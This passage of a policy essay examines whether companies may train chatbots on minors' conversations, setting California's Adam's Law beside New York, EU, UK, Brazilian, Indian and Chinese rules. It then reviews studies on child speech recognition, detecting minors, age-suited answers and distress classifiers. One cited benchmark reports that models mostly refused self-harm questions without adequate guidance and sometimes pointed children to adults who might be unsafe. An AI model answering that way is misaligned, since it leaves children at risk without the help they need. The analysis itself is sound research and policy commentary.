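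**General improvement** is harder to justify. Adam's Law uses the word "maintain" but not "improve", and maintaining a service normally means keeping it working. A company could argue that people expect chatbots to keep getting better, so improving one is part of maintaining it. But California's main privacy law lists improving, upgrading and enhancing a service alongside maintaining its quality, which suggests that lawmakers distinguish between the two.

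A company might also cite the bill's history, but it is weak evidence that lawmakers wanted to allow training on children's conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for an explicit ban on such training, and the Legislature did not add one. The draft at the time already barred every use it did not authorise, so a separate ban would have been redundant.

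Training a new product on a minor's chats usually fails the test, since a girl who asked about ratios did not request a shopping guide. It is less clear whether safety products fail. Suppose a company trains a self-harm classifier on its users' chats and sells it to other chatbot companies. The law bans selling minors' personal information, but a classifier that reveals nothing about any particular minor probably isn't personal information. The classifier would also protect users, though mostly those of other companies, and the law doesn't define whose safety counts.

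If courts read section 21813 this way, OpenAI will probably have to stop training its general models on identifiable chats from Californian teenagers. It now trains on these chats by default. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, so it would not normally cover recordings like those in the Alexa case.

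Adam's Law also doesn't cover properly de-identified data, because it uses the definition of personal information in the state's privacy law. A company could therefore remove the identifying details from a chat about ratios and train on it for any purpose, though it could not safely do this with a chat about a family quarrel. Senator Markey's federal bill covers chats even if they don't identify anyone.

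The other gap is that Section 21813 doesn't apply to companies that don't admit minors, so if a 15-year-old gets past such a company's age check, the company can probably train on his chats as if he were an adult. Age checks will probably be harder to pass than they are now, because companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Most will presumably check ages, since giving everyone those protections would mean giving up general training on adults' chats too. For apps, companies will rely mainly on an age signal from the user's phone or computer. For websites, Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General's proposed rules would not let companies simply accept the age a user claims.

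### Two days or three years

The June 2026 draft would have restricted training more practically. It would have put minors' accounts into an "ephemeral mode" by default, requiring the company to permanently delete each conversation from its systems within 48 hours. Only a parent could have changed this setting. A company can't easily train on chats it no longer has, and an investigator can find an old chat far more easily than prove that a company used one for an improper purpose.

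But the deadline would have hurt safety work too. As the committee described it, the definition of ephemeral mode had no exception for messages that could help train a classifier. Most of the chats left after two days would have come from families where a parent had turned on the chatbot's memory. A self-harm classifier has to recognise teenagers who hide their problems from their parents, and their chats would have been largely missing.

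The final law has no such deadline. It turns off memory by default, but the company may keep the chats for any permitted purpose.

Companies must keep some chats for at least three years. A company must preserve any record that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it if the company has alerted a parent to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or if it knows that a minor has died or seriously hurt herself because of her conversations with the chatbot. It may not delete the account during that period.

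Families and prosecutors may need these records as evidence. The records are also close to the best examples a self-harm classifier could learn from, since the company knows how some of the conversations ended. The duty to store them does not authorise training, so a company would have to justify any training under section 21813, which it could probably do for a classifier. The risk is that a company required to keep such sensitive records about minors will look for other uses for them.

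### How far "safety" can stretch

Critics of a safety-only rule can object that almost any improvement makes a chatbot safer for someone. A model that makes fewer factual errors gives bad medical advice less often. A model that understands teenagers' slang is less likely to misread a suicidal message, but it is also better at keeping teenagers entertained. Adam's Law widens the exception by adding "security" and "service integrity", which could cover detecting spam, fraud and attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. Those aims are legitimate but often have little to do with protecting minors.

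Even an honest company would find it hard to limit what a model learns to one purpose. Suppose it fine-tunes its main chatbot on 50,000 conversations with distressed teenagers. The chatbot may answer such teenagers better, but it will also learn how teenagers write, and the company will sell the same chatbot to everyone.

Defenders of the rule can reasonably point to the word "necessary". A company can reduce factual errors by training on adults' chats, so it doesn't need minors' chats for that. It needs them only for problems it can't solve with adults' chats. But the company decides privately what is necessary, before anyone else knows that it has trained on the chats.

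Lawmakers could have narrowed the exception by using a definition already in Adam's Law. The law defines "covered harm" as physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or unlawful discrimination. Companies must assess these risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. But Section 21813 refers only to "user safety." If it used the definition, a company might have to identify a specific risk in its assessment before training on minors' chats to reduce that risk. Training a model to understand slang better would then qualify only if the company could connect it to a harm such as missed suicide warnings. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that severe psychological harm is hard to interpret because children differ so much, but it is still much narrower than safety.

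### Keeping safety data for safety

One practical limit is to store safety data separately. The company would keep it where only the safety team can open it, record every access and set a date for deletion. Amazon's failure to restrict access to Alexa recordings shows why this matters. An outsider can check such a system fairly easily. But separate storage doesn't control a model once it has learned from the data, and it puts the most damaging chats in one place, where a thief could take them all.

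**Purpose-bound models** limit how a company can use a model after training it on minors' chats. The company would use the chats to train a separate classifier and never the chatbot itself. The classifier can't repeat the girl's story or be sold as a homework helper. The company would also have to promise not to use it for anything but safety, because a model that recognises lonely teenagers could also help a company work out whom it can keep talking longest, and the company could use the model's scores to train the chatbot.

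A classifier can detect the girl's trouble but can't improve the chatbot's reply. Staff could study what the classifier flags, write new conversations about similar problems and fine-tune the chatbot on those. That would be slower than using real chats, but it would keep minors' own words out of a product the company sells to everyone. This seems the best compromise for a company that wants the safety benefit but can't show that its main model won't leak its training data.

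Adam's Law relies more on audits. Large companies that already offer chatbots to minors must have an independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years. The auditor must describe the company's controls for complying with section 21813. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including many that make companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The data limits start in July 2027, so even a large company could train several models before its first audit. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause, but the public will see only a summary.

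The California Chamber of Commerce argues that audits are a poor way to make chatbots safer. It reports that companies audited under similar European laws have spent millions of dollars and struggled to find qualified auditors. Its objection has merit for harder questions, such as how a chatbot affects children's emotions. Checking which chats were used to train which model is easier, provided the company keeps a list of the datasets in each training run. Under the halted ballot measure, auditors would have tested chatbots through controlled accounts, without needing access to minors' real conversations. That protects privacy, but auditors can't reliably tell what a chatbot was trained on by talking to it.

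Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that deliberately trained a shopping guide on 10,000 minors' chats could owe $150 million, whereas Amazon paid about $31 per child profile. But only public prosecutors can enforce section 21813. Families can't sue over misuse of their data, which they would struggle to discover anyway, though they can sue over certain failures in a chatbot's design or crisis protocol.

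### New York and other states

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before California's data limits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law bans certain "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), one such feature is using information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

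The 12-hour rule probably doesn't stop a company from training on last week's chats, because the law bans features that operate during a conversation with the user, and training happens separately. The rule is better understood as a limit on memory. It restricts using sensitive information about a minor's health, not storing it, although Hochul said that chatbots could no longer keep it.

The 12-hour rule has no exception for safety, which could put some minors at risk. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to hurt himself, the rule bars the chatbot from using that on Tuesday to interpret a more ambiguous message. California's limit on memory, by contrast, exempts information needed to keep a minor safe.

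New York also bars companies from using information from age checks for anything except working out whether a user is a minor. They must then delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. They therefore can't train a better age-checking system on users' selfies, even though a better system might protect minors. Lawmakers can evidently write a purpose limit that leaves companies almost no room for loose interpretation, but such a limit also prevents some useful safety work.

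New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, much as the FTC did in the Kurbo case. The clearest case for such an order would be a company that kept information from age checks and trained on it. Adam's Law doesn't name this remedy, though it lets courts grant any other relief they think proper.

Few other states have tried to restrict training on minors' data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (March 2026) found such restrictions in only a small group of bills, including bills in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont. The forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It lists training restrictions in Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber.

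A law can restrict what a chatbot is trained to do without restricting the data used to train it. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* summarises a Tennessee law enacted in 2026 as making it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. A company could obey that law and still train on every conversation its chatbot has with a minor.

Markey's bill is more explicit than Adam's Law. It would make general training illegal, so a company would have to argue that its project fell within the safety exception. In California, a company can still argue that the law allows general training as part of maintaining the service.

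## What European, British and other national laws require

The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, covers almost every use of personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to train AI on anyone's identifiable conversations, even though the law doesn't mention AI training. Of the six possible bases, the two most relevant are consent and "legitimate interests". The second lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim, which they may do "in particular where the data subject is a child". The GDPR doesn't define "child", but regulators generally take it to mean anyone under 18.

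The age at which a minor can consent to an online service's use of her data varies by country. A 15-year-old can consent for herself in France, but in Germany, where the age is 16, a parent has to authorise it. These ages apply only to consent. A company that relies on legitimate interests instead doesn't have to ask the teenager or her parents, but it must let her object.

### The balancing test for a 15-year-old

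Suppose a 15-year-old boy in Munich asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War and then about the panic attacks he has before school. The company wants to train its next general model on the conversation without asking for consent. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sets out three steps for assessing such a plan. The EDPB brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the opinion leaves the decision in each case to them.

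**The aim** must be lawful, precise and real. The company should pass this step easily, because the board gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of an aim that may qualify.

**Necessity** is harder to show. The training must serve the aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The company would struggle to show that it needs the boy's questions about the war, since adults ask similar questions. It has a better case for the panic attacks if teenagers describe them differently from adults. The EDPB accepts that a company may use personal data to avoid bias and errors, but only if it specifies that purpose and can't achieve it with artificial or anonymised data. A company that says it needs teenagers' chats to train a model to understand teenagers would therefore have to produce evidence.

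**The balance** depends on how private the data is, how many people it concerns, whether they are children, and whether they could reasonably expect the use. Mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't prove that users expect it. The board also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, "particularly in the case where that user is a child". That case concerned data Meta collected about people across its own services and other websites, so a court might be more lenient about words a user typed straight into a chatbot. It is still the closest the EU's highest court has come to ruling on this question. Buchner's article on what the judgment means for minors, *Der Schutz von Minderjährigen in der Datenökonomie*, describes it as a serious interference with how large platforms operate.

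A company can strengthen its case for training with safeguards beyond what the law requires. The board's examples include replacing real names with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. With all of these, a company might justify training on the boy's history questions. I would be surprised if it could justify general training on the rest of his chat, but it would have a much better chance of justifying its use to train a classifier that recognises teenagers in distress.

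Even then, the GDPR separately bans the use of data about health, including panic attacks, and about sexuality, religion and a few other sensitive subjects unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. The obvious one is explicit consent, unless a national or EU law specifically permits the use. The Court of Justice has also held that when a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and can't separate out the sensitive items, the ban covers all of it. Read literally, that would cover almost any large collection of teenagers' chats, including the chats most useful for training a self-harm classifier.

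### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

If a company trains on minors' chats without a valid legal basis, regulators can fine it and order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the EDPB says they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. Regulators should consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved, and whether retraining would remedy it. European regulators can therefore issue an order similar to the American model deletion order in the Kurbo case, but only as a last resort.

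The consequences of unlawful training also depend on who runs the model and whether it contains personal data. A company that licenses another developer's model for a homework app should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, particularly if a court or regulator has already found a breach. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. Regulators could still punish the developer for the original training, but the developer might be able to keep the model, much as Amazon kept the speech models it had trained before deleting children's recordings.

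### Meta and children in adults' posts

Meta's plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram data is the best-documented test of these rules. Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the plan in March 2024. The commission is Meta's lead data protection regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. After the commission raised concerns, Meta paused the plan in June, and the commission then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above.

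Meta tried again in 2025 with a plan to train on public posts and comments from adults' accounts and on adults' conversations with its AI features, leaving out accounts belonging to minors. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made after the regulator's recommendations, including an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on both the training data and the model's answers. The commission let Meta go ahead on 27 May 2025 without formally approving the plan, and required a report that October on how well the safeguards worked. According to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the data could go into Llama, a family of models that Meta has released for download and so cannot recall.

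A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts, and lost on 23 May 2025. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs, and saw no reliable alternative to users' data. In the balancing test, it relied heavily on the posts already being public and searchable through search engines. Users could also object or make their posts private. The court found that users could not have expected the training when they posted before 26 June 2024, but it considered the chance to object sufficient protection.

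Even if minors' accounts are excluded, training data can include what other people post about minors. Suppose a grandmother publishes a photo of her eight-year-old grandson with a caption about his asthma and the name of his school. The boy has no account, so he has no setting to change. His grandmother can object to the use of her post, but if his school posts the same photo, nobody can object, because Meta offered no objection form for institutions' accounts. The court recognised both problems but concluded that the harm to people in other users' posts was likely to be small, given Meta's efforts to remove identifying details and the low chance that a model would repeat something that appeared only once in its training data.

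The boy's asthma is sensitive data. People who publish facts about their own health lose the protection of the ban on processing such data, but the boy didn't publish anything. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that, according to the judges, the ban applies in such a case only once the person concerned "activates" it by asking for the data to be removed. That rule works poorly for an eight-year-old, who is unlikely to know about the post, let alone the training. The judges were unsure about the activation requirement and left open whether it would have to be referred to the Court of Justice in the main proceedings.

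The court's press release said that the presence of minors' data and sensitive data did not tip the balance against Meta. The law firm Loschelder (2025) called this statement incomprehensible. The objection is fair, because winning a balancing test does not exempt a company from the ban on using sensitive data.

A second case, brought by a Dutch foundation in Schleswig-Holstein, focused more on children. The court there found that minors' data inevitably enters the training through adults' posts, according to PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*. But in August 2025 it dismissed the request without deciding whether the training was lawful, because the foundation had waited too long to seek an urgent order. In *AI hot mess* (2025), law professor Pesch finds shortcomings in both judgments and objects to undisclosed details of the Cologne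 procedure.

These cases offer little support for training on minors' conversations with chatbots. The Cologne ruling was provisional, and the consumer organisation had limited its request to public posts, so the judges did not consider even adults' chats with Meta AI. They sided with Meta mainly because the data was public, but a teenager's chat about panic attacks is private. Meta had also promised to exclude minors' accounts.

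### Italy and Replika

Replika is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. Its American owner, Luka, said that minors were not allowed to use it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. According to the EDPB's *AI*, a notice about the decision, the authority found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of data and had no age checks, at registration or later. The checks it added afterwards were still deficient.

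The Italian Data Protection Authority announced a separate investigation into how the model behind Replika was trained (*AI*, 2025). Its fine against Luka was not for training, and Luka's appeal against it was still pending in May 2026. The decision does show that a company can't avoid its duties to minors by formally banning them without checking whether they use the service.

### A proposed change to EU law

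In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. They would still have to pass the balancing test, which would still specifically mention children, and would have to give everyone an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

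For minors' chats, the proposed exception for sensitive data might matter more. A company would have to try to keep such data out of its training set and remove what it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it could leave the data in but would have to stop the model from revealing it. The exception would help a company whose general dataset contained a few stray remarks about panic attacks, but would do much less for one that deliberately collected such remarks to build a self-harm classifier, because it is for data a company has tried to avoid. The amendment would bring the EU closer to an opt-out rule for general training but would not make safety work much easier.

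### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and children there can consent to online services using their personal data from age 13. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, added the Children's Code, which has applied in full since September 2021. The code covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if those services aren't meant for them. Courts and the regulator must take the code into account, although it isn't itself a law.

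Under the code, companies should set children's privacy settings to "high" by default. Unless the child changes them, a company should use her data only as far as is essential to providing the service, and she should have to switch on each optional use herself. The code was written before ChatGPT and does not discuss training chatbots. But Microsoft runs a chatbot without training on signed-in minors' conversations, so it is hard to argue that such training is essential. On this reading, a company that trains on British teenagers' chats unless they opt out is going against the code.

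The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts part of this approach into law. When companies design services that children are likely to use, they must consider how best to protect and support children, and must recognise that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs at different ages. This duty doesn't prohibit any particular use of children's data.

The act also creates a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, for which a company can skip the balancing test. One is safeguarding vulnerable people, a group that includes everyone under 18. This gives a company a good argument for running a self-harm detector on teenagers' messages, and a reasonable one for training the detector on those messages if it can't train the detector without them. British law also has a safeguarding exception to the ban on using sensitive data, but it applies only where the company can't reasonably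 get consent or where asking would put the child at risk. British law therefore provides for safety work more explicitly than EU law does.

### Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority went further than Ireland's, which had raised concerns with Meta but had not banned the training. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It said Meta lacked a suitable legal basis, told users too little, made it hard to object, and used children's and teenagers' data without proper safeguards. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and simplify its objection form. Meta also agreed not to train on data from under-18s' accounts until the authority reached a final decision. Meta's European plan similarly let adults opt out and excluded minors.

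Brazil then passed a statute on children's safety online, the Digital ECA, which took effect in March 2026. It requires services that minors are likely to use to have the most protective settings by default, bars companies from relying on users' own word about their age where content is unsuitable for minors, and forbids profiling minors for targeted advertising. It has no specific rule on training AI models, but a company that wanted to train on a minor's chats would still have to comply with the general privacy law, which permits the use of children's and teenagers' data only in their best interests. Training a safety classifier could meet that test more easily than training a shopping guide, but regulators have not yet applied it to either.

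### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child and requires verifiable consent from a parent before a company uses a child's data. The act has no general "legitimate interests" basis that a company could rely on instead of consent. Under the timetable the government set in November 2025, the main duties begin in May 2027.

Under the Indian rule, a 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to contribute her chats and can't stop a parent from agreeing against her wishes. The act also forbids tracking children or monitoring their behaviour, even with parental consent, and forbids any use likely to harm their well-being. A self-harm classifier that analyses a teenager's messages over several weeks might count as behavioural monitoring. The government has exempted schools, health professionals and some protective purposes, such as keeping harmful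 content from children, but a general chatbot company would need its classifier to qualify for one of those exemptions.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats all data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to use it. Teenagers 14 and over can generally consent for themselves. For sensitive data, including health data, companies must ask for consent separately from other permissions.

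In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services, meaning chatbots that imitate a person's character and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have barred providers from training on the conversations or sensitive personal information of adults or minors without their separate consent, unless another law allowed it. It would also have required a guardian's separate consent before a provider shared data collected in a special mode for minors with anyone else, and it would have let guardians ask the provider to delete a minor's past conversations.

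The draft's guardian rule applied to sharing data but not to first-party training, and the American COPPA rule draws the same distinction. A 15-year-old could have agreed on her own to let a company train its own model on her chats, but the company would have needed her guardian's agreement to send them to an outside developer. The draft doesn't bind companies, and the final measures may treat either point differently. The 2021 law's rule on children under 14 applies regardless of the final measures.

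### Which answer each law comes nearest to

All five legal systems come closest to the view that training on minors' conversations should require consent, but they differ on who decides for a teenager and how much use of the conversations they allow for safety work.

| Law | Who decides about a 15-year-old's private chats | Room for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The teenager or a parent, depending on the country, if the company needs consent; otherwise the balancing test | Some, but sensitive chats may still need explicit consent |
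| UK | The teenager, with training off by default under the code | The most, through the safeguarding rules |
| Brazil | Unsettled; Meta agreed to exclude minors' accounts for the time being | Possible if the use is in minors' best interests |
| India | A parent | Little, because of the ban on behavioural monitoring |
| China | Usually the teenager; the 2025 draft required separate consent | No specific exception for training in the 2025 draft |

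The EU comes closest to allowing an opt-out rule, since a company can rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using chats that aren't sensitive, and the proposed amendment would make that easier. Brazil's treatment of Meta comes closest to a ban, but it applies only to Meta and only until the authority decides the case. None of the five jurisdictions prohibits all training on minors' conversations, but none clearly lets a company train a general model on a teenager's private chats just because she didn't opt out.

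## Whether real conversations with minors make models safer for them

Several of these laws let a company use minors' chats only if it needs them, so whether it may use them depends partly on whether they improve models in ways that other data can't. To be safer for minors, a model has to understand what a child says, notice that she is a child, answer at a level that suits her and recognise when she is in danger. The evidence that real chats help is much better for some of these abilities than for others.

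### Understanding children's speech

A voice assistant that mishears a question about medicine may answer a different question, so the accuracy of speech recognition can affect safety. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. With young children, they often count errors in phonemes instead of words. Phonemes are the separate sounds of a language, such as the "th" in "thumb".

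*PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on 334 recordings of mispronunciations by children aged 3 to 7 and 1,188 recordings of deliberate mispronunciations by adults. The table gives the phoneme error rates for some of the models.

| Model | Children | Adult actors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 31% | 11% |
| Microsoft's Azure Speech | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 52% | 9% |
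| BabAR, trained only on children's speech | 32% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned on adults' recordings | 30% | 9% |
| The same, with synthetic adult voices added | 26% | 4% |

The commercial models made three to six times as many errors on children as on adults. That probably exaggerates the gap, because the adults had training in phonetics and followed a script, while the children were naming pictures and spoke Spanish as well as English. But *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) also reports markedly higher error rates for children than for adults in the same conversations, which rules out most differences in equipment and setting as the cause. Error rates were highest for the children with the most severe autism symptoms.

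Training on children's recordings helps speech recognisers transcribe children more accurately. In an early experiment, *Kid-Whisper*, Attia and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on MyST, a collection of primary-school pupils' conversations with a virtual science tutor. The word error rate on MyST fell by about a third, from 13.9% to 9.1%. In *ChildVox*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate on MyST, 14.8%, for a larger version of Whisper after fine-tuning, probably because the two teams prepared the recordings differently. On recordings of autism assessments, the same model still had a word error rate of 40.2%. The main *ChildVox* results don't include error rates before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the children's recordings helped.

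Other comparisons don't isolate the effect of children's data. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026), Whisper got 33.2% of phonemes wrong and a model fine-tuned on children's recordings got 16.1% wrong. But the fine-tuned model could output only Italian sounds, which by itself prevented some mistakes. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuned models were better than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at judging whether a child had pronounced "r" correctly, but Gemini had received no training for that task.

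The PEDBench results also show that models can get better at children's speech without training on recordings of children. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, on adults reading sentences, and its error rate on children fell from 41% to 30%. Adding 550 clips of computer-generated adult voices making typical mistakes lowered it to 26%, compared with BabAR's 32%. The team had chosen those mistakes partly to match the ones in the children's recordings, which probably improved the result. The synthetic voices cut errors by 61% on the adult actors but only 12% on the children.

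On sentences read aloud by some other children, aged 6 to 11, BabAR got 38% of phonemes wrong, compared with 17% for the best general-purpose model. A company that wants a model to understand 9-year-olds' speech therefore needs recordings of children near that age, not just any children, or a very good general model.

Background noise can matter as much as age. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned Whisper model on two sets of recordings of Dutch children. Its word error rate was 5.5% on one set and 70.4% on the other, which was much noisier. This is the best argument for using recordings from ordinary use, since children talk to voice assistants in kitchens with the television on. Engineers can add that noise to clean recordings, but they can't easily reproduce how children shout to be heard over it.

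Training on children's recordings makes speech models more accurate, but none of these studies measured whether it reduced harm to children. They also provide little evidence about typed chats.

### Recognising that a user is a minor

A chatbot can adjust its answers for a minor only if it can detect that the user may be one. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using 8,328 artificial Chinese dialogues. In the 1,665 reserved for the final test, the speaker never states an age, so the model must infer it from remarks about exams, parents, rent or shifts at work.

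They scored models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people a model flags as minors who really are minors, and recall is the share of minors it flags. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. A perfect score is 1.

A small Gemini model scored 0.86 when asked only to judge whether the speaker was a minor. It scored 0.92 when it also had to quote its evidence, check whose life each clue described and compare the dialogue with similar ones. Fifty adults who read 40 dialogues, chosen to include many hard ones, got 73% right on average.

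The improvement came from better instructions and a library of artificial dialogues. The researchers did not change the model's weights. About half of the dialogues were based on anonymised posts by real people seeking help. The researchers did not test the system on a real platform, and artificial teenagers may leave clearer clues than real ones. Even a small error rate affects many people when most users are adults.

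In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two voice models on 70 questions that are harmless from an adult but risky from a child, such as how to fix a broken lamp. When the questions came in a synthetic child's voice, the models gave suitable answers 7% and 4% of the time before fine-tuning on other questions in synthetic voices, and 97% and 99% of the time afterward.

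That large improvement required no recordings of real children, but the researchers tested it only on synthetic voices. The training and test voices came from the same commercial speech generator, which offered just 11 realistic child voices. In a similar test of whether the models detected a speaker's gender, one model's score fell from 97% to 69% when the voices came from a different generator. That model's score may fall further with real children, such as a six-year-old with a cold.

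### Answering at the right level

For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions like those 7- to 11-year-olds ask and put them to 13 models. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. When nothing suggested that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.7 and 3.3. With a one-line instruction that they were answering a child aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

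The models evidently had much of the ability needed to talk to children and mostly failed to use it because they hadn't been told the user was a child. Telling them the user's age would fix this with less effort than more training on children's chats. But in longer conversations, some models' answers got worse with each follow-up question, at about the same rate whether or not the models had been told the child's age.

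Some of the failures were serious. When nothing indicated the user's age, 84% of answers to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, about a quarter recommended a parent or relative who might not be safe, and fewer than a third clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. The girl in the homework chat is worried about her parents' quarrel, so advice to talk to them would not help her much.

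Arif and colleagues then tried to fix these problems without using any child's private conversations. Six models wrote answers to the questions, a seventh criticised them, and the team fine-tuned a small model, KIDLlama, on 22,097 answers that earned full marks after revision. Three people compared KIDLlama's answers to 90 questions with those of a much larger model, preferring KIDLlama 60% of the time and the larger model 36% of the time. In 16 test cases about which adult a child could turn to, KIDLlama always named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, while the same model before fine-tuning never did.

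All the judges were adults or other models, and no child used KIDLlama. For the longer conversations, a model simulated the child. Human reviewers found 70% of its questions clearly childlike and another 26% childlike with minor problems. Real children might change the subject or misunderstand the answer. They might also stop replying, which the simulated child never did.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *CAREBench* (2026) reports gaps in every leading model it tested, using questions that a clinical psychologist and child-protection specialists reviewed or helped calibrate. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, found serious deficiencies in how models respond to both children and teenagers. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on invented scenarios, and even the best gave some harmful answers.

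These benchmarks show that chatbots need to get better at dealing with minors, but not that training on minors' real chats would help. None of them compares a chatbot trained on such chats with an otherwise identical one trained without them. Much of the case for using the chats depends on that comparison, which a company could make by leaving those chats out of one training run.

### Spotting distress and other risks

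At least one direct comparison exists for safety classifiers. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to flag risky exchanges between young people and chatbots, including signs of self-harm, grooming and manipulation. Fifteen people, 11 of them teenagers and four aged 18 to 21, shared 344 real conversations they had chosen. For the teenagers, the researchers obtained a parent's consent and then the teenager's own agreement. They split the conversations into 3,999 short exchanges, labelled the risky ones and added 8,450 exchanges written by AI models.

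They then trained the classifier again without each kind of data.

| Training data | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic exchanges | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic only | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Real only | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The classifier caught almost as many risky exchanges when trained without the real chats, but it raised more false alarms. Of every 100 exchanges it flagged, about 20 were harmless, compared with 12 when it was also trained on real chats. Leaving out the synthetic exchanges hurt its performance more, because the real ones contained too few examples of rare dangers. For instance, the 15 participants' chats included no examples of a chatbot impersonating someone.

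The difference of 0.03 in F1 may understate what real chats add. Almost three quarters of the test exchanges were synthetic, which favours a classifier trained on synthetic data. Nearly two thirds of all the test exchanges were risky, a far higher share than in ordinary use. When most chats are harmless, a classifier has many more chances to raise false alarms, which in the case of self-harm may frighten a family or lead reviewers to ignore the warnings.

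On the other hand, the study is small, and exchanges from the same 15 people were probably in both the training and test data, which would make real chats look more useful than they are. The paper also lists all 8,450 synthetic exchanges as training data, even though 2,124 of them were in the test. Its totals suggest that this is a writing error, but if the classifier was trained on test examples, the synthetic data would look more useful than it is.

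More importantly, the synthetic exchanges weren't independent of the real ones. Yu and colleagues based their scenarios on interviews with young people and on patterns in the real chats they had collected. While reading those chats, they also found seven kinds of risk that an earlier list had missed, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to cross someone's boundaries. The "synthetic only" classifier therefore benefited from the real chats even though it never trained on them. The experiment measures how much training on real chats adds once researchers have already learned from reading them, which was a modest reduction in false alarms.

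Existing safety tools did badly on the same test. OpenAI's moderation tool caught under 5% of the risky exchanges, and the best of the others caught 66%. Their makers had designed them to find partly different content, such as hate speech and explicit threats. Most of the improvement came from defining young people's risks properly and training on examples of them, regardless of who wrote the examples.

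Minors' chats are even less essential for addressing one kind of grooming risk, which is that people will use a model to harm children. CAREBench also tests whether a model refuses these people. Many of them are adults, so a company that left out minors' chats would still have most examples of their requests.

### When children's approval makes a model worse

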